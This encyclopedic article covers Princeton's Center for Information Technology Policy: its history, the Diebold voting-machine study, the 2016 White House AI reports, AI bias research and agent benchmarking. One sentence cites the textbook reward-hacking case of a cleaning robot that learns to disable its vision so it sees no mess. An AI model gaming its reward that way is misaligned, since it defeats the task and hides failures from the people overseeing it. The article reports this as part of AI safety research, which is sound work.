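# Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy: History and AI Policy Work

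## How the center was founded and how it is organized

The Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) is a research center at Princeton University that studies how digital technology affects society and how law and policy should respond. The engineering school and the School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA), called the Woodrow Wilson School until 2020, run it jointly. Computer scientists work there alongside sociologists, lawyers and former government officials. In its first years the center was best known for exposing flaws in voting machines. Much of its work now concerns artificial intelligence, and a call for applications from CITP (2025) lists three research areas: "Data science, AI and society", digital platforms, and privacy and security.

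### The plan of 2005

Princeton announced the center in December 2005, with the computer scientist Edward Felten as its first director. In Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Center to address societal issues driven by technology* (2005), Felten said that governments were making important decisions about technology without understanding it properly, and that scientists and engineers often did not think through the social effects of what they built or the regulation it might provoke. The sociologist Paul DiMaggio, who was to take part in the center, said that most social scientists did not understand the technology and that the technologists were not talking to them. DiMaggio and some colleagues had already tried holding irregular lunches on the subject under the name "Group Without Acronym", according to Shea's *Brave new world*, a 2010 profile of the center.

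Princeton planned to address this through a series of projects. For each one, it would choose a problem and bring in specialists from universities, business, government and nonprofits to work on it for 18 months. Each project would end with a report and a policy briefing in Washington. Possible topics included spam and phishing, computer viruses, medical privacy, electronic voting and the regulation of wireless communication. The university intended to raise money first and start on the first topic in autumn 2006.

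When Shea visited four years later, the center worked differently. His profile describes graduate students publishing a string of security papers under Felten's supervision, visiting fellows who each brought a subject of their own, and a few conferences, one of them in Washington. It mentions no 18-month projects. The need for speed may partly explain the difference. The center's first well-known study, of a voting machine, took less than five months from the day the researchers got the machine to Felten's testimony in Congress. A project on the original timetable would have produced its results long after the election in question.

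Accounts differ on when the center began. Rouse (2023), in *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*, gives 2005, the year the center was announced. Shea gives "2005–06", which includes the months of planning before its work began. Princeton University's *Gift expands impact of Center for Information Technology Policy* (2018) gives 2007 without explanation. That date is hard to defend because a university press release from September 2006 already called CITP "a new center" and quoted Felten as its director. The center itself marked its fifteenth year in 2020, so it counts from 2005.

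### Edward Felten

Felten came to Princeton in 1993 and worked on parallel computing. Two years later two graduate students, Drew Dean and Dan Wallach, told him that the new web browsers and the Java programming language had many security holes. The paper the three wrote about this in 1996 turned him towards security and policy, according to *Ed Felten*, CITP's biography of him. He was later the government's main technical witness when it sued Microsoft for protecting its Windows monopoly by bundling in a web browser. He testified that the browser could be detached from Windows, which made the bundling look like a business choice rather than a technical necessity. The court found that Microsoft had broken the law.

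Felten also learned about the law through a dispute over his own research. In 2000 a consortium of music and electronics companies offered a prize to anyone who could defeat its copy protection for music files. Felten and several colleagues defeated it and planned to publish a paper explaining how. The companies argued that the paper was a circumvention tool under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against bypassing copy protection. Shea writes that they sued and later dropped the suit; CITP's biography mentions only threats of lawsuits from companies in those years. Felten spent 2001–02 at Stanford Law School studying the laws involved. He had planned to write a book there but started a blog, Freedom to Tinker, instead.

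In November 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, named Felten its first chief technologist. He was to advise it on online privacy, cybersecurity, and mergers and anticompetitive conduct in the technology industry. In Princeton University's *FTC appoints Princeton computer scientist Felten as chief technologist* (2010), he called the post a chance to "see the policy-making process from the inside". He took a one-year leave starting in January 2011 but stayed at the FTC until August 2012, according to Princeton University's *Felten Joins White House as Deputy Chief Technology Officer* (2015), which announced his second federal post.

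### The voting machine study

The best early example of the center's method is its work on the AccuVote-TS, a Diebold touch-screen voting machine. Felten and two graduate students, Ariel Feldman and Alex Halderman, got one from a private party in May 2006 and spent the summer analyzing its hardware and software. On 13 September they reported in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine* (Feldman, Halderman and Felten, 2006) that an attacker needed as little as one minute with the machine or its removable memory card to install software that stole votes. The software changed every record, log and counter to match the false result, so comparing them would not reveal the fraud. The researchers also showed that such code could spread by itself from machine to machine through the memory cards.

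The TS and its newer relative, the TSx, were together the most widely used electronic voting system in the United States. Feldman, Halderman and Felten found that 357 counties, with nearly 10% of the country's registered voters, were due to use them in the November 2006 election. Maryland and Georgia had the TS in every county.

The team put the paper on CITP's website with a ten-minute video for people who would not read the paper. In the video's mock election, Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British, beats George Washington even though Washington received more votes. Princeton University's *Researchers reveal 'extremely serious' vulnerabilities in e-voting machines* (2006) quotes Felten as saying the purpose was to help public officials "make wise decisions about how to secure elections".

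Diebold replied that election offices protect the machines with security tape and numbered seals, that election workers are honest, and that the machines are never connected to a network. The researchers responded on Freedom to Tinker. Their paper had already explained why tape and seals would not stop the attacks, and they noted that Diebold had not claimed otherwise. The virus spread on memory cards, so it did not need a network. Diebold's remaining argument was that an attack was unlikely. The study showed what an attacker could do but gave no evidence that anyone had done it. But if one minute with one machine was enough to start an infection, relying on every worker to be honest was a weak defense.

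On 28 September, fifteen days after the release, Felten repeated the attack before the Committee on House Administration, which handles election matters for the House of Representatives. He put a memory card into a slot on the side of an AccuVote-TS. The slot was behind a locked door, which Felten said he had been able to open with a key he bought. InternetNews' *Congress Debates E-Voting Security* also reports that he told the committee that tampering with paper ballots can shift a few hundred votes, while tampering with electronic voting can decide a whole election. Another witness ran elections in a Georgia county, and so had to manage these machines that November.

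The center used the same approach on other products. In 2008 Felten and his students showed that a laptop's memory keeps its contents for several seconds after the power goes off, and for hours if someone freezes the chips, so a thief could read secrets from a machine that its owner had switched off. The researchers sometimes built tools as well. After a 2009 talk at CITP about the eight cents a page that the federal government charged for electronic court records, two graduate students, Tim Lee and Harlan Yu, wrote a browser add-on that saved each document a user bought to a free public archive. By late 2010 the archive held more than two million documents. It also worsened an old problem with court records, because many of the files contained Social Security numbers and the names of minors that lawyers should have removed. Lee then trained software to find this information.

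The center has worked on voting throughout its history. The computer scientist Andrew Appel was for years an expert witness in a lawsuit challenging New Jersey's paperless voting machines. In 2026 Max Springer, a mathematician and former postdoctoral fellow at the center, wrote on its blog about an algorithmic failure that undermines the secret ballot in Georgia and other states.

### Directors

Felten led CITP for 13 years, apart from his two periods in government. The table gives the succession.

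| Period | Leader | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to January 2011 | Edward Felten | Founding director |
| January 2011 to January 2012 | Margaret Martonosi (acting) | Felten at the FTC |
| 2012 to 2015 | Edward Felten | |
| 2015 to early 2017 | Nick Feamster (acting) | Felten at the White House |
| Early 2017 to 2019 | Edward Felten | |
| 2019 to June 2020 | Matthew Salganik (interim) | |
| July 2020 to June 2022 | Matthew Salganik | |
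| July 2022 to June 2023 | Prateek Mittal (interim) | Narayanan on sabbatical |
| From July 2023 | Arvind Narayanan | |

It is unclear who ran the center between January 2012, when Martonosi's term ended according to her CV, and Felten's departure from the FTC seven months later. Felten retired from Princeton in 2021 and went on to a blockchain company he had co-founded.

Salganik, a sociologist, is the only one of the six from outside computer science and engineering. The technical backgrounds of the other five fit the contrast Felten drew between CITP and its larger rival, Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. He told Shea that Berkman was "dominated by lawyers" and said Princeton offered "more technical horsepower".

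### Who pays for it

CITP started small. Shea put its budget in 2010 at roughly $500,000 a year, which covered events, visiting fellows and staff other than professors. Part of the money came from Microsoft, the company Felten had testified against. Asked whether a center with corporate donors could be independent, Felten pointed to the quality of the work and to peer review. That answer is fair for academic papers but applies less well to a policy center's other work. For example, the voting machine study reached Congress the year before it appeared in the proceedings of an academic workshop.

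Larger gifts came later. In 2018 an anonymous donor funded a program on technology and democracy that included a policy clinic and fellowships for doctoral students in technical fields. The Huo Family Foundation's *In Conversation With… Professor Matthew Salganik* (2022) puts the foundation's grants to CITP at $5,815,000. CITP has announced that the Siegel Family Endowment supports its fellows program, and a summer program that places students in government offices is named after the endowment. A visiting professorship is still named after Microsoft.

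### How it works now

Most people who come to CITP stay for a year or two. Its fellows program has three paid, in-person tracks: one for recent PhDs, who usually work with a particular professor for a year and may renew for a second; one for visiting professionals, such as the investigative journalist Hilke Schellmann in 2025–26; and one for visiting professors. A separate program, Emerging Scholars, hires people with a bachelor's degree as research staff for two years and lets them take Princeton classes. One of its aims is to improve their chances of getting into graduate school.

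For 2026–27 CITP announced three visiting faculty members, five postdoctoral researchers and three Emerging Scholars, with graduate students to follow. AI runs through most of their work:

- Eamon Duede, a philosopher of science from Purdue University, studies what AI does to scientific discovery. In autumn 2026 he and the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli wrote about OpenAI's AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
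- Shira Zilberstein, a sociologist, studies how the people who develop AI for healthcare justify its social value and try to secure it.
- Tanvi Prem, an Emerging Scholar, has tested with a colleague whether chatbots take account of state restrictions on election betting when Texans ask about it.

That colleague was Mihir Kshirsagar, who leads the Tech Policy Clinic. A former lawyer in the New York attorney general's office, he has run the clinic since it opened in spring 2019 with money from the anonymous gift. It is loosely modeled on a law school clinic, where students and staff work on real clients' problems. Salganik, in Princeton University's *CITP* (2020), called a workshop with the FTC in autumn 2019 the best example. Princeton researchers had partly automated the search for "dark patterns", web designs that may trick shoppers, so they could measure how common these were on a scale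 nobody had before. FTC staff came to Princeton to discuss how the findings could help them protect consumers, and told the researchers about other problems they were seeing. The clinic has also invited organizations to bring a problem and return a week later for suggestions; the Wikimedia Foundation, *The New York Times* and a member of the Federal Election Commission did so. Since 2025 it has run a forum on AI for state legislators.

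The Technology Fellows Program is also meant for state and local governments. CITP (2025) launched it because their regulators are short of technical staff. These fellows are technologists with at least three years' experience and some time in government, and they give five to eight hours a month without moving to Princeton. CITP hoped for six to ten fellows and began with six. Two of them, both formerly at the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, have since helped write a briefing on digital fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its combination of settings and features, often without the user's knowledge.

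The center offers Princeton students lunch seminars, reading groups and, since 2010, an undergraduate certificate, roughly what other universities call a minor. Narayanan opened the 2026–27 seminar series by arguing for building AI that assists workers rather than AI that replaces them. Kshirsagar then asked on the center's blog whether the amount of money going into AI allows that choice. The blog, now called CITP Blog, began as Felten's personal site, Freedom to Tinker, and grew into a publication with many authors.

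CITP now shares the study of AI and society at Princeton with another unit. In September 2026 the university created Data and Intelligent Systems, a unit for AI and data science. It has new initiatives on AI alignment and safety, led by the computer scientist Elad Hazan, and on AI's place in society, led by the sociologist Janet Vertesi and the historian Matt Jones. Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026) does not list CITP among the existing centers and programs that the unit takes in. The visible links between the two are through individuals, since Vertesi also advises CITP postdocs and Zilberstein is affiliated with both.

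## Felten at the White House and Mayer at the Justice Department

Two CITP professors have held federal posts dealing with AI. Felten helped set the Obama administration's AI agenda in 2016, and Jonathan Mayer became the Justice Department's first chief AI officer in 2024.

### Felten's AI initiative

The White House (2015) announced on 11 May 2015 that Felten would join its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as deputy US chief technology officer. According to CITP, he served full-time from 1 June 2015 to 31 December 2016. He arrived as the government was responding to the theft of personnel and security clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management, and he worked on the cybersecurity plan that followed.

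AI probably took more of Felten's time than anything else. In Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he called himself the "quarterback" of the administration's AI initiative. He said it began partly because companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI the most important thing they worked on, and machines could suddenly do tasks, such as recognizing images, that had long seemed far off. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had also warned publicly that people might one day lose control of a superhuman machine.

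In May 2016 the administration set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI within the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including NASA and the CIA, and seven White House offices. Between 24 May and 7 July, OSTP held five public workshops with universities and other partners on law and governance (Seattle), social good (Washington), AI's future (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and social and economic effects (New York). More than 2,000 people attended in person.

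OSTP also asked the public how the country should prepare for AI. Felten and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser in the same office, released the 161 responses that September (Felten and Lyons 2016). The commenters generally opposed broad regulation of AI and preferred to adapt existing rules. Because these people and organizations had chosen to write in, their views were weak evidence of what the wider public wanted.

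The National Science and Technology Council published the main report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October 2016. Felten's two superiors signed the opening letter, and the acknowledgments credit government staff without naming authors, so readers can't tell what he wrote. But he co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report, and he later defended many of the same positions under his own name.

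### The 23 recommendations

| Subject | Numbers | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | 1–2 | Apply AI to social problems; release government data for training it |
| Government's own use | 3–4 | Help agencies use AI and share good practice |
| Regulation | 5–9 | Bring in technical experts; share transport safety data; adapt rules for drones and automated vehicles |
| Research and workforce | 10–14 | Track AI milestones; fund basic research; study the supply of AI workers |
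| Economy | 15 | Publish a second report on automation and jobs |
| Fairness and safety | 16–19 | Require evidence of fairness; teach ethics; develop AI safety engineering |
| International relations and security | 20–23 | Work with other countries; connect AI and cybersecurity; finish a policy on autonomous weapons |

Most of these ask agencies to explore, monitor or improve something. None proposes a new law or a new regulator for AI.

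Recommendation 5 is that agencies should involve senior technical experts when they regulate products containing AI. For example, human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car that matches them must handle many rare situations correctly. Some of these require breaking a rule, such as crossing a double yellow line to avoid a crash. A regulator who knows only vehicle law will struggle to judge whether a machine learning system has been tested enough on such cases. Felten had raised the same problem when Princeton founded CITP.

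Recommendations 10 to 12 concern early warning. The subcommittee would report AI milestones to senior officials, the government would monitor progress abroad, and companies would tell the government when a milestone was near. Researchers at the workshops suggested three kinds of milestone. The first was success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. The second was a single method replacing several specialized ones. The third was transfer learning, the most commonly cited technical challenge, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish, for instance, might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. The plan's weak point was that it relied on companies to volunteer information. The National Science and Technology Council itself noted that competition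 might make commercial labs more secretive.

Under Recommendation 16, federal agencies should test AI systems for effectiveness and fairness when using them in important decisions about individuals. Recommendation 17 extends this to state and local governments through the terms of federal grants. At the workshops, speakers often cited ProPublica's evidence of racial bias in a commercial tool that some judges used to predict reoffending.

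Bias can also arise when nobody intends it and the data fairly represent the population. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gave the example of a model that detects false names on an online service. The model may learn that a first name found only once in the data is probably invented. This works well for most people, but a small ethnic group with its own first names will have more unique names, so the model will wrongly flag its members more often. A test of overall accuracy could easily miss these errors because the group is small. The recommendations do not specify how much evidence is enough, which left each agency to set its own standard.

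Recommendation 19 was that AI and safety professionals should build a mature field of AI safety engineering. Engineers who build aircraft and power plants have established ways to test a design, manage its risks and make a "safety case", a documented argument that it is safe. AI developers still relied heavily on intuition and experiment. Participants at the Pittsburgh workshop discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, spoke there. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so learns to disable its vision. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Safety cases were already well established in other industries, and there is no sign that OpenAI took the idea from the 2016 report.

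### Two related reports

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) on the same day. Felten's subcommittee ordered the plan on 15 June 2016 and told the drafters to concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to fund. Another NSTC subcommittee then formed a task force to write it, which did not include Felten. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence agencies' research arm, led the task force. The plan sets out seven strategies, including long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, safety, shared datasets and better ways to measure AI systems.

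The Executive Office of the President released the third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on 20 December, carrying out recommendation 15 within ten weeks. A team from five White House offices produced it. Estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9% to 47%. The team proposed investing in AI, training people for new kinds of work, and strengthening support for workers who lost their jobs. Felten's office was one of the five, but he did not sign the report, and GeekWire describes Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, presenting it to reporters. Felten's contribution to this report is therefore the hardest to show. He led the wider initiative it drew on, but economists and domestic policy staff had a large part in this stage.

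### The argument about superintelligence

Hawking's and Musk's warnings had helped prompt the initiative, but the National Science and Technology Council concluded that such fears "should have little impact on current policy". The council distinguished narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, from general AI, which would be at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, and expected general AI to be decades away. Until then, it thought the best preparation was to tackle the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems and to fund research on longer-term risks. Since those steps were worth taking anyway, the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified.

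This was a reasonable way to choose first steps in 2016. Research on the cleaning robot's faulty reward would help with ordinary products and might help with much more capable systems. The milestone recommendations also gave the government a way to notice when it needed to reconsider its approach.

But people can agree on a list of policies and still disagree about how much to do. Someone who expected superintelligence to be dangerous would have wanted far more money for safety research, and might have started early on international agreements, which take years to negotiate. The council's argument is not a reason to reject either step.

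The argument also fails for any policy that is worthwhile only if the danger is real. The clearest example is a ban on developing superintelligence, the subject of Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball Debate Ban Superintelligence*. If the fears are mistaken, a ban gives up large benefits for very little. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, has called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, his proposals include export controls on chips, tighter security at US labs and an agreement with China that would ban certain dangerous uses. A government might want chip controls and better security for ordinary military reasons, but slowing AI down is much harder to justify unless the danger is serious.

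The council could set such policies aside because it thought general AI was far off. The opening letter of its report called AI with broad abilities at or above human level "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. The December report changed this to "unlikely" without explanation.

The evidence in the October report did not support that much confidence. The report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least even odds by 2040. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, those researchers could agree with the White House only if they put at least 40 percentage points of probability on the four years after 2036. The report also cites a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years out were rarely better than a coin toss.

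Halfway to 2036, the forecast looks poor. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. These are largely software tasks, but the same models also write, translate and analyze data. The council had thought it infeasible to generalize a single narrow system this way.

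In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

Some prominent developers think the gaps will close soon. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His description is close to the council's definition of general AI. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026. Both men lead work at a company that sells AI, and they could be wrong, but it would be hard today to defend calling general AI by 2036 "very unlikely."

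### Felten's testimony in 2017

Felten took a similar position after he left government. In *Digital Decision-Making* (Felten, 2017), his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 12 December, he stated, "There is no need to create special regulations for AI." He argued that where AI entered a regulated activity, such as driving or flying, existing rules already protected the public and regulators could adjust them. He also expected narrow AI to remain the right focus for policy for at least the next decade.

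These two claims depend on each other. An AI system that does one job usually falls under the regulator that oversees that job. But a general-purpose chatbot can give medical advice, write software and discuss an election, so no single regulator is clearly in charge of it. Felten also says little in this argument about uses of AI in activities that nobody regulates.

He wanted the government to play a role in AI. He told the senators that developers should not "slam on the brakes" but should steer the technology to protect safety, fairness and accountability. He also asked for more research funding and for policies to attract foreign experts.

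Felten's most developed proposal was about accountability. Publishing a system's code helps outsiders inspect it, but the code may contain trade secrets, and even the designers may not understand everything the system will do. Felten suggested that developers state which safety or fairness properties a system has, and under what conditions, and support those claims with tests, design reviews and monitoring. The proposal applied the idea behind recommendation 19 to fairness as well as physical safety.

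Felten showed no sign of changing his mind in the posts he wrote for CITP's blog soon afterwards. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) covered the first two in early January. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten described himself as a skeptic about the "Singularity", a future moment when machine intelligence explodes in capability. He argued that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, another author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that human population growth had sped up from about 0.001% a year to 1% over the long run. Christiano accepted that growth must eventually hit limits, but asked whether it could first reach 10% or 100% a year.

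Felten also used chess as evidence, noting in Boing Boing's extract from the series that computers' chess ratings had risen in roughly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. So a huge increase in what goes into an AI system may produce only steady improvement in what it can do.

In *Singularity Skepticism 4* he turned to tasks with right and wrong answers. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one is worth W, and a system makes errors at rate e, the average value of an answer is R − e(R − W). AI adds nothing until its error rate falls below the human rate, h, and even a perfect system adds only h(R − W). If people are wrong 5% of the time, AI can gain only 5% of the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. Most of that gain comes soon after AI overtakes people, and then progress levels off.

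The calculation is correct, but it works best for tasks that people already do well. When nobody can solve a problem, such as an unsolved one in mathematics, the human error rate is 100% and the possible gain is all of R − W. A commenter also objected that a sudden improvement across most tasks at once would change human life, even if each task had a ceiling. Felten acknowledged that his model was too simple to be a full account.

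After returning from Washington, he acknowledged to Princeton Alumni Weekly that the growing power of large technology companies might lead to "a mild increase in regulation". He was talking about the companies' influence in general, so this does not contradict what he told the Senate about AI.

### Mayer at the Justice Department

Mayer's job was to manage AI within the Justice Department. He has a law degree and a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, and he had worked as a technologist at the Federal Communications Commission and advised Kamala Harris when she was a senator. He joined Princeton's faculty in 2018 and became one of CITP's resident professors. Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser* reports that he started at the end of January 2024, committed to at least 12 months and planned to return to Princeton.

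The Justice Department announced in February that Mayer would hold two new posts. As chief science and technology advisor, he was to advise the attorney general on cybersecurity, AI and other technology, and help recruit technical staff, according to the department's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer*. As chief AI officer, he was to work on AI across the department and with other agencies. He would also lead the new Emerging Technology Board, which coordinated and governed the department's use of AI and other new technology. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required large federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers.

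FedScoop's *DOJ picks Princeton computer scientist as its chief AI officer* counted 15 uses of AI in the Justice Department's public inventory, including machine translation at the FBI and software for detecting gunshots. The FBI was also in the "initiation" phase of using Amazon Rekognition, which analyzes images and video. Neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to Rekognition's facial recognition features. The inventory shows what Mayer took on, but not whether he or the board changed or stopped any of these uses.

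The main public document on AI from Mayer's term is the department's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (December 2024). It covers surveillance and identification, forensic analysis, predictive policing, and tools that estimate the risk a person poses. People at Felten's workshops had worried about predictive policing and risk scores eight years earlier. Executive Order 14110 required the report, so its existence alone is not evidence of Mayer's influence.

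### What lasted

Felten could bring 20 agencies together and shape their discussions, but he could not make them follow the recommendations. Mayer's formal role covered much less of the government, though he led a board that helped govern actual systems. Both men served presidents whose successors had different priorities.

The 2016 research plan survived best. In September 2018 the Trump administration asked the public how to revise it (Computing Community Consortium, 2018). MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, replied that the original was technically accurate. Gil's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), another response, carries a government disclaimer showing that Felten's subcommittee still existed that October. The 2019 revision kept all seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with the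 private sector. This is good evidence that the initiative had a lasting effect, although Felten commissioned the plan and did not write it.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a few days before Mayer's minimum 12 months ended, but the chief AI officer post remained. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to keep or appoint such an officer and to convene a board to govern their use of AI. It also required testing before agencies used AI in decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, a requirement much like recommendation 16 from 2016.

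## Ethics case studies and research on what AI can do

### The Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics

In the autumn after Felten returned from Washington, CITP and Princeton's University Center for Human Values began the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics. (The Princeton AI Dialogues, a later series of briefings for policymakers, is separate.) Philosophers, political theorists and machine learning experts met at two invitation-only workshops, in October 2017 and March 2018, to discuss ethical problems that real AI systems raise. According to CITP's *Princeton Dialogues of AI and Ethics*, the project also held a public conference in March 2018 on international aspects of AI and its effects on democracy.

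The main product was a set of fictional case studies for university courses and corporate training. Princeton Engineering's *Princeton collaboration brings new insights to the ethics of artificial intelligence* reports that Chloé Bakalar and Bendert Zevenbergen, two visiting fellows at CITP, played key roles in writing them. The first four, released in May 2018, cover a healthcare app, software that identifies sounds, the "optimizing" of schools, and chatbots for law enforcement. Later studies cover automated hiring and data analysis in the public sector.

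In August 2018 the project won a $200,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative. Hwang said in *AI Initiative Partners with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy* that the money would support workshops with people from industry and a new set of case studies for release in 2019. He argued that companies rarely disclosed the ethical problems they ran into, so public case studies could help others facing the same problems.

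The new set seems never to have appeared. The fifth study came out in December 2018, before the new ones were due, and the project's download page, Princeton University's *Case Study PDFs*, still listed only six in July 2026. CITP later built on the case studies with a research program, described in its *Dialogues in AI and Work*, about what algorithmic tools mean to groups such as engineers, entrepreneurs and government employees.

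### "Hiring by Machine"

Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics based its case studies on existing technology and invented the people and companies, according to its *Case Study Methodology*. It put discussion questions inside each story as well as at the end, so that students stop to argue before they know what happens next. The narrative also moves between the people involved, to encourage readers to look for the pressures that led to a conflict instead of a "bad actor". Each study is five to ten pages long, so students have to read it before class.

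The fifth study, Princeton University's *Hiring by Machine* (2018), is a good example of the method. Army veterans start a nonprofit software company, Strategeion, with the unofficial motto "leave no one behind". They mostly hire other veterans, who often struggle to find civilian work, and these hires do well and stay. After a magazine praises the company, it gets almost 100 applications for every job, and its human resources staff cannot keep up.

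The company's developers build a system called PARiS to help. They train it on dozens of résumés from current and former employees whom the company considered excellent or especially poor. PARiS scores each new résumé by its resemblance to the good ones and discards any below a threshold. After a few weeks, its lists consistently match those the staff would have made, so the staff gradually stop checking them.

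Then PARiS rejects Hara, a computer science student who uses a wheelchair, within hours of her application. A staff member reads her résumé and thinks she is as strong as the company's best employees. The engineers had designed PARiS not to discriminate against protected groups, and many of the veterans in its training data used wheelchairs. They eventually find that PARiS had learned to treat a history of sports as a sign of a good fit, because veterans' résumés tended to mention athletics. Hara had used a wheelchair all her life and had no such history.

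The staff had tested PARiS by comparing lists of recommended candidates, so they learned little about the good candidates it had rejected. Reading a random sample of the rejected résumés would have been a better check.

Hara objects that the system judged her on something irrelevant to the job. She also thinks a person who can feel regret should make a decision this important. Employees complain that they gave the company their résumés to apply for jobs and never agreed to let it use them as training data.

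Strategeion's lawyers are too confident that the company is legally safe just because PARiS did not discriminate intentionally. The Americans with Disabilities Act also restricts hiring criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related.

Deciding what a fair system would do is harder. If fairness means judging everyone on relevant merits, PARiS should ignore sports. But some of Hara's supporters want it to favor disabled applicants, to make up for past exclusion. Strategeion already does something similar for veterans, and that policy skewed the data. If the company widens its idea of a good fit, it may help Hara but hire fewer of the people it was founded to help. Melissa Lane, who directed the Center for Human Values, told Princeton Engineering that philosophers had always known of different views of fairness but had not always had to work out the consequences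 of building one into an algorithm.

Teachers outside Princeton have used the study. Yamamura's *Professional Ethics in Action Exercises* turned it into a shorter exercise with space for written answers. In April 2026, an Italian student group analyzed it in *IL CASO STRATEIGON GRUPPO 6*, drawing on the European Union's AI Act, which postdates the 2018 study. These examples show that the material has remained useful over time and in other settings, but not how many people have used it or whether any company changed its hiring because of it.

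### Measuring bias in language

PARiS picked up a bias from data that nobody had intended to be biased. Narayanan had already helped measure the same effect in language. In 2017, he, Aylin Caliskan and Joanna Bryson published a study in *Science* on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. They used an embedding trained on 840 billion words and symbols of web text.

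They adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words such as "flower" and "pleasant". For each word w, they calculated its average similarity to a set of pleasant words, minus its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones. Call this s(w). They then compared two groups of words, X and Y:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across both groups

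A d of zero means no difference, and the largest possible value is 2. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, with a d of 1.50, and European American first names were closer to them than African American first names were, with a d of 1.41. When the researchers replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with words about careers and family, male names were closer to the career words than female names were, with a d of 1.81.

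The embedding also reflected facts. The strength of its association between an occupation and women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of that occupation's workers who were women. So a system can learn prejudices and accurate statistics in the same way, and a developer who removes the prejudices may lose some of the statistics too. The study did not test whether any product treated people unfairly, and today's chatbots work very differently from these embeddings.

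### Predicting how lives turn out

Salganik, who later directed CITP, used the Fragile Families Challenge to test whether machine learning can predict what will happen to a person, given enough data. He and his colleagues drew on a long-running survey of more than 4,000 families with children born around 2000 in large US cities. Interviewers had collected nearly 13,000 variables about each family between the child's birth and age 9.

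The organizers gave researchers all of this data, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. Teams had to predict the outcomes for families whose results they could not see, so they could not adjust a model until it happened to fit the answers. 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

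The score was R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors / the squared errors from always guessing the average). A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were barely better than a simple regression with four variables a sociologist picked.

This is strong evidence against buying a complicated model for such decisions without first comparing it with a simple one. It is weaker evidence that life outcomes are unpredictable in principle, because a few thousand families is a small dataset for machine learning, the Challenge took place in 2017, and a government agency might have more recent information about a family than a six-year-old survey.

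### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Narayanan's research team now focuses on AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or using websites. An agent combines a language model with a "scaffold", the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Test results are hard to compare because developers often use different scaffolds and do not report costs.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents HAL, a common system for these tests. The team ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000. Letting a model reason for longer reduced its accuracy in most of the comparisons. Price was also a poor guide to accuracy. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost.

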